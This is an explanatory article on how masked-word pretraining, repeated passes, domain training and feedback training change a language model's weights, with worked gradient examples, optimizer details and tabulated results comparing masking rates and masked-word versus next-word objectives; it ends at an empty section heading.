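# How masked-word pretraining and fine-tuning with human feedback change a language model's parameters

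## What does one training step change in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes some words and assigns a probability to each candidate for a missing or following word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that store what it has learned. They start out random, and training adjusts them step by step. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists 117 million parameters for GPT-1, an OpenAI model from 2018, and 405 billion for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its own models, has 1.6 trillion.

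Developers adjust these numbers in several ways, four of which matter here. Masked-word training hides some words in a text and changes the weights so that the model gets better at restoring them from the words on both sides. Repeated passes, or epochs, train the model on the same collection of text more than once. Domain training continues the process on text from a single field, such as medicine or law. Feedback training, used late in building a chat assistant, changes the weights according to judgements about which answers are better.

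Most chat models begin with next-word training, where the model predicts each word from the words before it, and never go through masked-word training. A single training step works the same way in both kinds of training.

### From a sentence to a probability

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next word should be "Paris". The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a row of numbers, called a vector, for each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, for translation. Its token vectors had 512 numbers each, compared with 16,384 in the largest Llama 3.1 model. To represent word order, the original transformer adds a second vector to each token's vector, which depends only on the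 token's position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 6 in the original encoder and 126 in the largest Llama. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately.

Attention multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how much the first should take from the second. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and the layer's output is the average of the values, weighted by those fractions. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and keys of length d, the formula is

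Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Attention can bring information from "capital" and "France" to the position of "is". A next-word model sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their fractions zero, so no position can use the words it should predict. Masked-word models don't have this restriction.

The feed-forward layer takes the resulting vector x and computes

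FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

In the original transformer, the matrix W₁ expands 512 numbers to 2,048, the max function sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ reduces the result to 512 numbers again. These two matrices hold about 2.1 million weights per encoder block, twice as many as the attention matrices, and much of the research on where models store facts focuses on them. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so the vector at "is" accumulates contributions from successive layers.

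After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a list of raw scores, the logits, with one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax makes probabilities out of them. For a token k with logit yₖ,

pₖ = exp(yₖ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

If the vocabulary contained only "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write text, the program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the whole computation again.

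### The loss and the error signal

Training needs a single number, the loss, to measure how bad a prediction was. The loss for word prediction, usually called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the right token is "Paris" and 2.41 if it is "Rome". A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the right token approaches zero. Next-word training computes a loss at every position in a text, but masked-word training does so only at the hidden positions.

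The gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Computing it weight by weight would be hopeless with billions of weights. Backpropagation gets all the values in one backward sweep through the network, starting from the logits, where the calculation is very simple. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, write as δ, is

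- pₖ − 1 for the right token,
- pₖ for every other token.

If the correct token is "Paris", the errors are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. A larger logit for "Paris" would lower the loss, and larger logits for the other two tokens would raise it in proportion to the probability the model assigned to each. The sweep then carries this error vector back through the network. At a matrix W, it multiplies the error by the transpose of W, and it makes a similar correction at each of the other operations. Each layer therefore receives its own error vector, with one entry for each number in its output.

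### The update for one matrix

Suppose a layer computes z = xW, where x is the vector coming in, z the vector going out and W the weight matrix, and suppose the error that arrives at z is δ. Written out, the j-th output is

zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢWᵢⱼ

The weight Wᵢⱼ affects only zⱼ, and a small change in it changes zⱼ by xᵢ times as much. A change in zⱼ in turn changes the loss at the rate δⱼ. By the chain rule the gradient for that weight is the product xᵢδⱼ. The full table of such products, one for each pair of an input number and an error number, is the outer product of x and δ, or xᵀδ. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights a short way against the gradient:

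ΔW = −η xᵀδ

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that engineers choose. A text contains many tokens, each with its own input and its own error at this layer, and a training step works on a whole batch of texts at once. The update adds up their products:

ΔW = −η Σₜ xₜᵀδₜ

If the layer receives the same x again after a step on a single token, its output is x(W + ΔW) = z − η‖x‖²δ, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The output has moved in the direction opposite to the error δ. For a different input x′, the output moves by −η(x′·x)δ, so the effect depends on the dot product of the two inputs. A step on one sentence therefore also changes the layer's output for every other sentence whose vectors overlap with those of the first. This overlap lets a model apply what it has learned to sentences that were not in its training data, but it also means that new training can damage old abilities.

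The formula also limits the update's rank, the number of independent directions among its rows. In a single outer product, every row is a multiple of the same vector δ, so the matrix has rank one. The gradient for a sequence of n tokens is a sum of n such matrices, so its rank is at most n, and it is lower when some of the vectors are linear combinations of others. Katz and colleagues state this result as a lemma. Vectors in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, have 12,288 numbers, but a twenty-token sentence can change one of its matrices in at most twenty independent directions.

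The limit on the gradient's rank has no effect in large-scale pretraining, because a batch holds far more tokens than any weight matrix has rows. It matters when training on a few short texts. Even then, it applies only to the raw gradient, and the rule that developers normally use to turn the gradient into a weight change may not preserve the rank.

### Adam and the size of a step

Under plain gradient descent, a weight whose gradient is a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times less. Developers of language models mostly use a different rule, Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to remove that dependence. For each weight it keeps two running averages, m of the gradient g and v of the squared gradient:

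m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Δw = −η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose their influence on the averages, and typical values are 0.9 and 0.999. The hats show that both averages have been corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If a weight has the same gradient g at every step, then m̂ equals g, √v̂ equals the absolute value of g, and their ratio is plus or minus one. The weight therefore moves by η whether the gradient is 1,000 or 0.001. More generally, multiplying all gradients by the same factor doesn't change the step, because the factor cancels in the ratio. Kingma and Ba conclude that the learning rate roughly caps the step. The step can exceed η in one extreme case, when a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time and suddenly is not. With the usual constants, the weight can then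 move by about three times η.

Real gradients come from random batches and often change sign from one step to the next, so positive and negative values cancel in m while their squares add up in v. This makes the step smaller. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical step in practice at 0.2 to 0.4 times the learning rate, measured as a root-mean-square average over the weights. kexue.fm's *Why is Adam's Update RMS 0.2?* derives the lower figure by assuming that gradients are pure noise, which gives an expected step of √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) times the learning rate, or 0.23 times for β₁ = 0.9. This crude assumption gives a result close to the one seen in practice, which suggests that the gradient from any one batch is mostly noise, and that a weight moves far only when small pushes in the same direction recur over many batches.

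Two refinements are widely used. AdamW, the standard version for language models, also shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, which stops weights from growing without limit. Muon is newer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first serious challenger to AdamW in nearly a decade. It rescales each matrix's averaged gradient as a whole, so that all the gradient's independent directions have equal strength. Liu and colleagues found that Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the computation. *DeepSeek-V4* uses Muon for most matrices and AdamW for the token vectors, the output matrix and a few smaller parts.

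Muon's users scale its steps to match the size of AdamW's, which lets them keep the same learning rates. The sizes match on average over a matrix, but individual weights may move by more or less.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a recent run that used a learning rate of 0.00026 for most of training, with Muon steps scaled to 0.18 times that rate. A typical weight in the matrices updated by Muon thus moved by about 0.00005 per step, which is small enough that the number format used to store the weights starts to matter. The run processed 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, or roughly 447,000 steps. *Dion* (2025) estimates about a million steps for the largest Llama 3 model.

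### What a step leaves behind

One training step changes nearly all of a model's weights, each by a very small amount. This should be true even of models that use only part of the network for each token. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token, so a single token yields a gradient for about 3 per cent of them. But a batch contains tens of millions of tokens, which together should produce gradients for practically all the parameters.

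The step changes the values of the existing weights without adding new ones, and it does not store the text anywhere. Once the program has added up the outer products, it no longer needs the sentence or the vectors x and δ computed from it. All that remains of the sentence is a small contribution to a sum over the whole batch, which is added to the sums from all earlier steps. Models can sometimes reproduce a passage from their training text word for word, but they generate it token by token from the same weights that produce everything else.

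Ordinary use of a language model doesn't change its weights. When somebody types a question, the program runs only the forward computation, from tokens to probabilities. It has no right answer to compare the model's output with, so it computes no loss and makes no update. Xiao and Zhu show how one model, with the same parameters throughout, can judge a sentence's grammar or translate it into Chinese depending on the instructions in the prompt. A chatbot can refer to earlier parts of a conversation because that text is still part of its input. A company may later add saved conversations to its training data, but this requires a new round of training, which produces a new set of weights.

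### One update rule for all four kinds of training

Masked-word training, repeated passes, domain training and feedback training all change a matrix through the same sum of outer products. They differ in where the text comes from and in the error signal. One extra factor in the formula, a coefficient c for each token, is enough to cover most of the variation:

ΔW = −η Σₜ cₜ xₜᵀδₜ

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) used such a coefficient to compare methods of fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already trained model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, extend the comparison to next-word pretraining, where the coefficient is 1 for every token, whether the sentence it comes from is careful or careless. The coefficient is also 1 in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce example answers. In SFT, the selection of examples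 determines which answers the model learns to favor, as the reward does in other methods.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main form of feedback training, the model writes answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, scores them. The coefficient is the score minus a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. When the coefficient is negative, the step makes the answer less likely.

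| Kind of training | Source of the text | Coefficient c |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-word training | A general corpus | 1 at hidden tokens, 0 elsewhere |
| Repeated passes | The same corpus again | As on the first pass, but the errors δ differ because the weights have moved |
| Domain training | Text from one field | 1 at each token the model has to predict |
| Feedback training (RLHF) | The model's own new answers | Score minus a drift penalty; may be negative |

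Under Adam, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients matter, but their overall scale hardly does, because doubling all of them doubles every gradient and Adam's normalization cancels the factor.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, go further and argue that SFT and reinforcement learning share an objective, so developers can combine them in one loss without conflict. The algebra supports the shared form, but it doesn't show that the two methods have similar effects on a model. Lv and colleagues also point out that the methods estimate the gradient with different amounts of bias and noise.

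Developers now also mix the stages more freely than a list of four suggests. *DeepSeek-V4*'s developers first pretrained a base model on next-word prediction. They then made separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for each. Finally, they merged more than ten of these specialists into one model. They had this model write its own text and trained it to match the specialists' probabilities over the entire vocabulary at each token it wrote.

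## How does guessing masked words train the weights?

Masked-word training took its standard form when *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google transformer built to analyse text, for example to find the answer to a question in a passage. For this, the vector at each word should reflect the words on both sides. But if every position can attend to every other, information about a word also reaches the position that has to predict it, and the weights learn only to copy. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid the words the model had to predict, an idea they took from the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from 1953.

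Models of this type, called encoders, turn text into vectors and don't normally generate text. They take little compute to run, and Park, Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *UltraBERT* that developers still use them to search documents and to filter the training data of larger models. The experiments below all use encoders, so their results may not apply to chat models.

### BERT's masking rule

For each text, the program picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random. At each of these positions it does one of three things:

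- 80 per cent of the time, it replaces the token with a placeholder, the mask token.
- 10 per cent of the time, it puts in a random token from the vocabulary.
- 10 per cent of the time, it leaves the token as it is.

In all three cases the model has to predict the original token. Overall, 12 per cent of all tokens become mask tokens, 1.5 per cent become random tokens, and 1.5 per cent stay the same but still count in the loss. The remaining 85 per cent serve only as context.

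The mask token hides the original word. But if the program used it every time, the weights would adapt to input with mask tokens, which the texts people give the model after pretraining don't contain. The random tokens mean that any visible word might be wrong, so the model has to compare each word with its context. The unchanged tokens keep the vector at a visible word close to that word, which is nearly always the right one.

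With M for the set of chosen positions, xᵢ for the original token at position i and x̃ for the altered text, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over i in M only

The model predicts each chosen token separately. If the program hides two neighbouring words, neither prediction can use the other.

The evidence for the two exceptions is weak. Devlin and colleagues compared their mix with a version that used the mask token every time. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the fine-tuned models scored 84.2 with the mix and 84.3 without it. The mix helped more at finding names in a text, especially when the researchers froze BERT's weights and trained a small network on its output. In that setup, the model scored 94.9 with the mix and 94.0 without it. This makes sense, because frozen weights cannot adapt to text without mask tokens. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked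 Language Modeling?* (2022), Wettig, Gao and colleagues found the mix slightly worse on four of five tests after fine-tuning, and they recommend using only the mask token. They also note that the loss at unchanged tokens is very small. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the error there is only −0.01, so that token barely changes the weights.

BERT had a second loss. Each input contained two stretches of text, and the model predicted whether the second followed the first in the original text. Devlin and colleagues found that this helped, but Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) replicated BERT at Facebook in *RoBERTa* and got equal or slightly better results without it.

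### One update, worked through

A model with a vocabulary of only "cat", "mailman" and "moon" might be trained on the sentence "The dog barked at the MASK", where the hidden word is "moon". After the last block, the vector at the masked position is h = (1, 0.5). The output matrix holds one vector for each candidate, and the dot product of that vector with h is the candidate's logit. The output vector for "cat" is (2, 0), so its logit is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.

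| Candidate | Output vector | Logit | Probability | Error | New output vector | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | (1.933, −0.033) | 0.644 |
| mailman | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 | (0.976, −0.012) | 0.250 |
| moon | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.090 | −0.910 | (0.091, 0.045) | 0.106 |

The loss is −log 0.090 = 2.41. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent changes each output vector by −0.1 times its error times h. For "moon", the new vector is

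(0, 0) − 0.1 × (−0.910) × (1, 0.5) = (0.091, 0.045)

With h unchanged, the logits are now 1.917, 0.969 and 0.114. The probability of "moon" has risen from 0.090 to 0.106, and the loss has fallen to 2.24. The step moved the vector for "moon" towards h and the other two away from it. The probability of "mailman" has also risen slightly, even though its logit fell, because the logit of "cat" fell by more.

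"Cat" is still by far the most probable word, which is reasonable because dogs do bark at cats. The training text contains many sentences about barking dogs, and each one raises the probability of its own hidden word. Over time, the probabilities should settle near the proportions in which the words occur in such contexts. Real steps are also much smaller than this one, as BERT's learning rate peaked at 0.0001.

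Each of the about 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary receives an error at every chosen position, although most of these errors are close to zero. BERT uses the same vectors for input and output, so a step that changes the output vector of "moon" also changes the input vector the network uses wherever "moon" appears. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) suggest that masked-word training is especially good at training these vectors because each prediction updates all of them.

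### How visible words shape the update

The rest of the network learns from the error at h. Backpropagation computes it from the old output vectors, each multiplied by its candidate's error:

0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.245 × (1, 0) − 0.910 × (0, 0) = (1.575, 0)

A smaller first number in h would lower the logits of "cat" and "mailman" and leave the logit of "moon" at zero, so the lower layers should change to reduce this number. The second entry is zero because all three output vectors had a zero in second place.

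To see where the error goes next, suppose that h comes directly from an attention layer. It is then an average of the value vectors of all the words in the sentence. Say that "barked" has an attention weight of 0.5, "dog" has 0.3, and the other words share the remaining 0.2. Changing the value vector of "barked" changes h by half as much, so "barked" receives half of the error, (0.79, 0), and "dog" receives (0.47, 0). In general, if g is the error at h and aⱼ is the attention weight of word j, the error at that word's value vector is aⱼg. Each value vector is the word's incoming vector xⱼ times the value matrix W_V, so the update for this matrix is

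ΔW_V = −η Σⱼ aⱼ xⱼᵀg

The update is a sum over every position in the sentence, so each word contributes in proportion to the attention it received, even though the loss came from one hidden word.

The attention weights themselves also change. Let vⱼ be the value vector of word j and sⱼ its attention score before the softmax. The derivative of the loss with respect to that score is

aⱼ (g·vⱼ − g·h)

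The dot product g·vⱼ measures how far the word's value vector points in the direction that raises the loss, and g·h is the average of this quantity over the sentence. A training step therefore changes the query and key matrices to lower the scores of words whose g·vⱼ is above average and raise the scores of those below it. If "barked" helps predict the hidden word, the masked position will take more from "barked" the next time, and from similar words in similar sentences.

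The error continues from the value and key vectors down into the lower blocks at the positions of "dog" and "barked". There it also changes the feed-forward layers and finally the input vectors of the two words. Only the parts of the network above the last attention layer get no error at the positions of visible words, because no information moves between positions after that layer. Visible tokens have a coefficient of 0 in the general update formula because they have no loss of their own, but errors from the hidden words still reach them.

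### Fixed and fresh masks

BERT's original program chose the masks once, before training began. For variety, it made ten copies of the data with different masks, and the model trained on each copy four times. In *RoBERTa*, Liu and colleagues compared this with drawing a new mask every time a text came up. New masks raised the score on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, from 78.3 to 78.7 and lowered the MNLI score from 84.3 to 84.0. These differences are too small to matter much, but drawing new masks avoids storing ten copies of the data, and Liu and colleagues adopted this method.

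Fresh masks should matter more in longer training. With ten fixed masks at 15 per cent, a given token has about a 20 per cent chance (0.85¹⁰) of never being a target. Repeating those masks doesn't change that chance, but using forty fresh masks lowers it to about 0.15 per cent.

### How much text to hide

Hiding 15 per cent of the tokens was a compromise, because hiding too many leaves too little context to predict from, while hiding too few wastes computation by yielding few predictions from each pass through the network. Wettig and colleagues varied the number of predictions separately from the share of tokens hidden. They got fewer predictions by hiding 40 per cent of the tokens but computing the loss on only half of those. They got more by making several copies of a text, hiding different words in each, and training on all the copies.

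| Tokens hidden in each copy | Tokens predicted in total | MNLI score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 |

Results improve when the model predicts more words and when fewer words are hidden. But the setting in the last row needs eight copies of each text, and so about eight times the computation. With a single copy, a developer can only raise or lower the prediction and masking rates together.

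On that basis, Wettig and colleagues found that the best masking rate rose with model size: 15 per cent for a model with 51 million parameters, 20 per cent for one with 124 million and 40 per cent for one with 354 million. They suggest that larger models cope better with missing context. Masking 80 per cent of a text makes it unreadable to a person, yet the largest model lost only 3.4 points on MNLI when trained at that rate. A model with random weights lost 22.7 points, so training at 80 per cent still gave most of the benefit of pretraining.

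A higher masking rate also makes each blank harder to fill. If the program hides only "Hong" in "Hong Kong", the model can fill it in from the next word alone. To prevent this, some methods hide whole phrases. Wettig and colleagues found that raising the rate from 15 to 40 per cent makes random masking about eight times as likely to cover such a phrase completely. They also found that random masking at its best rate did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

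Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, ran a larger comparison. They trained models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters at four masking rates, each on 100 billion tokens, and fine-tuned them on twelve datasets. The average scores for question answering and for document retrieval, meaning the search for relevant texts, were:

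| Task | Model size | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 210M | 51.7 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 48.7 |
| Question answering | 610M | 65.0 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Question answering | 1B | 68.4 | 62.0 | 70.3 | 69.6 |
| Retrieval | 210M | 74.7 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Retrieval | 610M | 77.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Retrieval | 1B | 79.2 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

They conclude that no single masking rate is best, and that larger models tend to benefit from higher rates. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends mostly on the largest model, since the 610-million-parameter model did best at 20 per cent on everything except retrieval. The drop at 30 per cent in the two larger models is also odd. It may be chance, as each combination of size and rate had only one pretraining run.

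Park and colleagues dispute the link between model size and the best masking rate. They trained encoders of 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 1 to 5 trillion tokens, using more text for lower masking rates, until further training no longer improved the test scores. At every size, lower rates were better for classification and question answering, and a rate of 50 per cent was best for retrieval. Their smallest model scored 89.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with 6 per cent masking and 87.5 with 50 per cent. On the retrieval benchmark BEIR, it scored 43.5 with 6 per cent masking and 45.0 with 50 per cent.

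Their explanation is that the earlier studies stopped too soon. With tens of billions of tokens, a high masking rate does better partly because it gives more predictions per text and so trains the model faster. With trillions of tokens, this advantage disappears, but the model still has less context to predict from. This is plausible, and Wettig and colleagues had seen a hint of it when they trained for more than four times as long and the scores at 40 per cent were only similar to those at 15 per cent. Faster training is still a good reason for a developer with a small budget to choose a higher rate.

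The masking rate also affects the weights. Park and colleagues compared a model trained at 6 per cent with one trained at 50 per cent. The input vectors were almost identical, but the output matrices clearly differed, with the 6 per cent model's matrix concentrated in fewer directions. Every error passes through the output matrix before it reaches the rest of the network, so they suspected that training one matrix at both rates would cause a conflict. They mixed texts masked at 5 and 50 per cent in every batch and gave each rate its own output matrix. This model scored 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR, about as good as the best single rate on each benchmark. With a shared matrix, the scores were 88.9 and 44.7.

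Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025) derived a similar trade-off mathematically in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*. They replaced the network with a linear regression that predicts one feature of the data from the others. With n samples and a masking rate of p, the feature is a target in about pn samples, and each input is missing with probability p. Raising p gives the regression more examples but fewer visible inputs in each. The best rate depends on the size of the model and on how closely the target is related to the other features, which fits the finding that different tasks favour different rates.

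Dong and colleagues propose drawing the masking rate at random for each example, and report gains over fixed rates for text, images and DNA. Park and colleagues tried random rates between 5 and 50 per cent and got roughly the same results as with a fixed 30 per cent. Another proposal, which *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) traces to work from 2023, is to start with a high rate and lower it during training. In Park and colleagues' tests, lowering the rate from 50 to 6 per cent gave a lower GLUE score than keeping it at 6 per cent throughout. *Mask and You Shall Receive* adapts the choice of words, more often hiding words that the model predicts poorly. Easy words produce small errors, so predicting them changes the weights little.

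### Replaced-token detection

At 15 per cent masking, a batch of 256 texts with 512 tokens each yields about 20,000 predictions from 131,000 tokens. Clark and colleagues designed ELECTRA in 2020 to get a training signal from every token. A small masked-word model, the generator, fills the blanks with plausible words. A second, larger model, the discriminator, then estimates the probability D that each token in the completed text is the original. Its loss is −log D for an original token and −log(1 − D) for a replaced one. In the example, the generator might fill the blank with "cat", and the discriminator should then mark "cat" as replaced and the other five words as original.

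The error at each position is D − 1 for an original token and D for a replacement. This gives one number at every position, whereas masked-word training gives one for each token in the vocabulary, but only at the masked positions. The generator and discriminator train together, but the discriminator's error doesn't flow back into the generator, because picking a word is a discrete choice with no gradient. After pretraining, developers discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator.

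ELECTRA scored 85.0 on GLUE, against 82.2 for a BERT model of the same size. Clark and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out why. When they computed the discriminator's loss only at the 15 per cent of positions that the generator had filled, the score fell to 82.4, so most of the gain came from learning at every position. Ordinary masked-word training with the generator's words in place of mask tokens also scored 82.4. That was only 0.2 points more than BERT, so the mismatch that BERT's 10 per cent exceptions were meant to reduce was a minor problem.

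A large ELECTRA model matched RoBERTa with less than a quarter of the computation, which mattered a great deal when computing budgets were small. Park and colleagues found that some of ELECTRA's advantage in classification remains after training to saturation, but that it is greatest at a masking rate of around 15 per cent and nearly vanishes at 3 per cent, where there are few blanks to fill. Earlier work had found that ELECTRA's method, replaced-token detection, harms retrieval. Since low masking rates are better for classification, Park and colleagues kept ordinary masked-word training for UltraBERT.

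## How does masked-word training differ from next-word training?

Masked-word training (technically masked language modelling, or MLM) and next-word training (causal language modelling, or CLM) use the same kind of network and the same cross-entropy loss. They differ in which words the model can use for a prediction and in how many predictions it makes from each text. For a text of T tokens, with x̃ standing for the text after some words have been hidden, the losses are

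Next-word: L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all T positions

Masked-word: L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the hidden positions only

A next-word model training on the sentence "The dog barked at the moon" predicts "dog" from "The", "barked" from "The dog", and so on up to "moon", all in one pass through the network. A masked-word model might predict only "barked", but it can use the words on both sides, "The dog" and "at the moon".

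| | Next-word training | Masked-word training |
|---|---|---|
| Words available for a prediction | Those to the left | Visible words on both sides |
| Positions with a loss | All | The hidden ones, usually 15 to 50 per cent |
| Input | The original text | Text with placeholders |

Next-word training makes more predictions from each text, but the model's vector for a word can't depend on the words after it. In "the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" is therefore exactly the same as in "the bank of England". A masked-word model can use the later words to give the two banks different vectors. This matters for search and classification, where a program works with the vectors themselves, but less for writing, where the later words don't exist yet.

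Prediction errors pass backwards through the same connections the model used to make the predictions. In next-word training, the vector at a word receives errors from the predictions made at that position and later ones, while in masked-word training it receives them from predictions of hidden words on both sides.

In next-word training, the loss summed over a text is minus the logarithm of the text's probability, because that probability is the product of the next-word probabilities. The masked-word loss at a fixed masking rate doesn't correspond to the probability of a text in this way.

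### A controlled comparison

Published encoders and chat models differ in size, data and training recipe as well as objective, so comparing them directly is not very informative. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, whose masking-rate results appear above, controlled for these differences. Their 38 models share one architecture and trained on the same English web texts in the same order. For fine-tuning, they tried six learning rates with five random seeds each, with more than 15,000 runs in total. They let every model attend in both directions during fine-tuning, including those that had previously attended only to preceding text.

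The average scores, with 40 per cent masking for the masked-word models, were:

| Task | Objective | 210M | 610M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | Masked-word | 84.9 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Sentence classification | Next-word | 82.8 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Finding names | Masked-word | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Finding names | Next-word | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 |
| Question answering | Masked-word | 49.4 | 62.8 | 70.3 |
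| Question answering | Next-word | 39.3 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | Masked-word | 75.8 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Retrieval | Next-word | 72.8 | 76.2 | 78.7 |

Masked-word training gives clearly better results than next-word training on classification and question answering, a smaller advantage on retrieval, and none on finding names. But some of these averages depend heavily on one dataset. In question answering, the 610-million-parameter next-word model scored 0.4 on ReCoRD, while the masked-word model scored 39.9. ReCoRD is a fill-in-the-blank test, which may favour masked-word training. Without it, the average gap in question answering falls from 21 points to about 11. In classification, the largest models scored almost the same on judging film reviews (92.9 and 92.5) but very differently on MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences (84.4 and 71.9).

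The next-word models also had at most 1,000 fine-tuning steps to learn to use the words on the right. This sudden change may account for part of their deficit.

Early in training, the order was different. The retrieval scores of the 610-million-parameter models developed like this:

| Training steps | Masked-word | Next-word |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30.6 | 47.8 |
| 5,000 | 54.5 | 65.2 |
| 10,000 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
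| 20,000 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 40,000 | 79.3 | 76.1 |

The number of predictions seems to explain most of the early lead. At 40 per cent masking, 5,000 steps of masked-word training include as many predictions as 2,000 steps of next-word training. At those two points, the masked-word and next-word models scored 72.5 and 73.6 on classification, 89.4 and 89.5 on finding names, 27.9 and 26.9 on question answering, and 54.5 and 47.8 on retrieval. The comparison is rough because the learning rate was still rising during the first 2,000 steps, which puts the next-word model at a disadvantage. Still, it gives no sign that the network learns more from a next-word prediction than from a masked-word prediction.

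The scores of next-word models also varied less with the learning rate used for fine-tuning, so a developer who can't try six learning rates is less likely to end up with a bad result.

### Using both objectives in turn

If next-word training is faster at the start and masked-word training is better in the end, it makes sense to use them in that order. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with 610 million parameters and a fixed total of 42,000 steps:

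| Share of next-word steps | Classification | Finding names | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Using next-word training for the first quarter of pretraining and masked-word training for the rest gave better results than masked-word training alone on all four kinds of task, although the gain in retrieval is small enough to be noise. With an even split, question answering got worse.

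The gains are smaller than they look, because 40 per cent was not the best masking rate for a model of this size on most tasks. Masked-word training alone at 20 per cent scored 87.6 on classification, 92.8 on finding names and 65.0 on question answering. The mixed schedule still beats these scores, but by only 0.3 points on classification and finding names.

In another experiment, the researchers gave finished models 22,000 more steps each of masked-word training, or about 52 billion tokens. The model that had started with next-word training scored higher on classification (88.4 to 87.5) and on finding names. It was slightly behind on question answering and level on retrieval. The researchers conclude that starting from one of the many existing next-word models is currently the best way to get a strong encoder.

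Weller, Ricci and colleagues disagree in *Seq vs Seq* (2025). They trained pairs of encoders and next-word models, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in their training objective and the direction of attention. On MNLI, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while a next-word model with 400 million scored 88.2.

Training the finished models with the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens left the next-word models' MNLI scores about the same. It helped more in retrieval, but the 400-million-parameter next-word model still scored 41.4 after the switch, against 42.2 for the encoder.

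Encoders switched to next-word training did worse on generative tasks than models trained on next words throughout, and the gap grew with model size. At 68 million parameters, the two scored about the same. At 1 billion, the switched encoder was more than 6 points behind on average, and it scored 18.9 against 32.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest models had a shorter schedule for the switch, which may explain some of the gap. The switched encoder did better on the multiple-choice test MMLU, scoring 37.0 against 27.0.

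Weller and colleagues think the earlier result comes from stopping at 100 billion tokens, when next-word training still benefits from making more predictions per text. This is plausible and agrees with the matched comparison above. But the two teams also gave their models different shares of training after the switch. Weller and colleagues switched objectives for 50 billion tokens after 2 trillion, about 2.5 per cent of the training, while the models that roughly caught up in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' runs had spent a fifth or more of their training on masked words. The results are compatible if a model needs a lot of training on the objective that suits its eventual use, and if a short initial next-word phase saves time when the training run is short. Nobody seems to have tested an early switch in a run of trillions of tokens.

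### Which models use which objective

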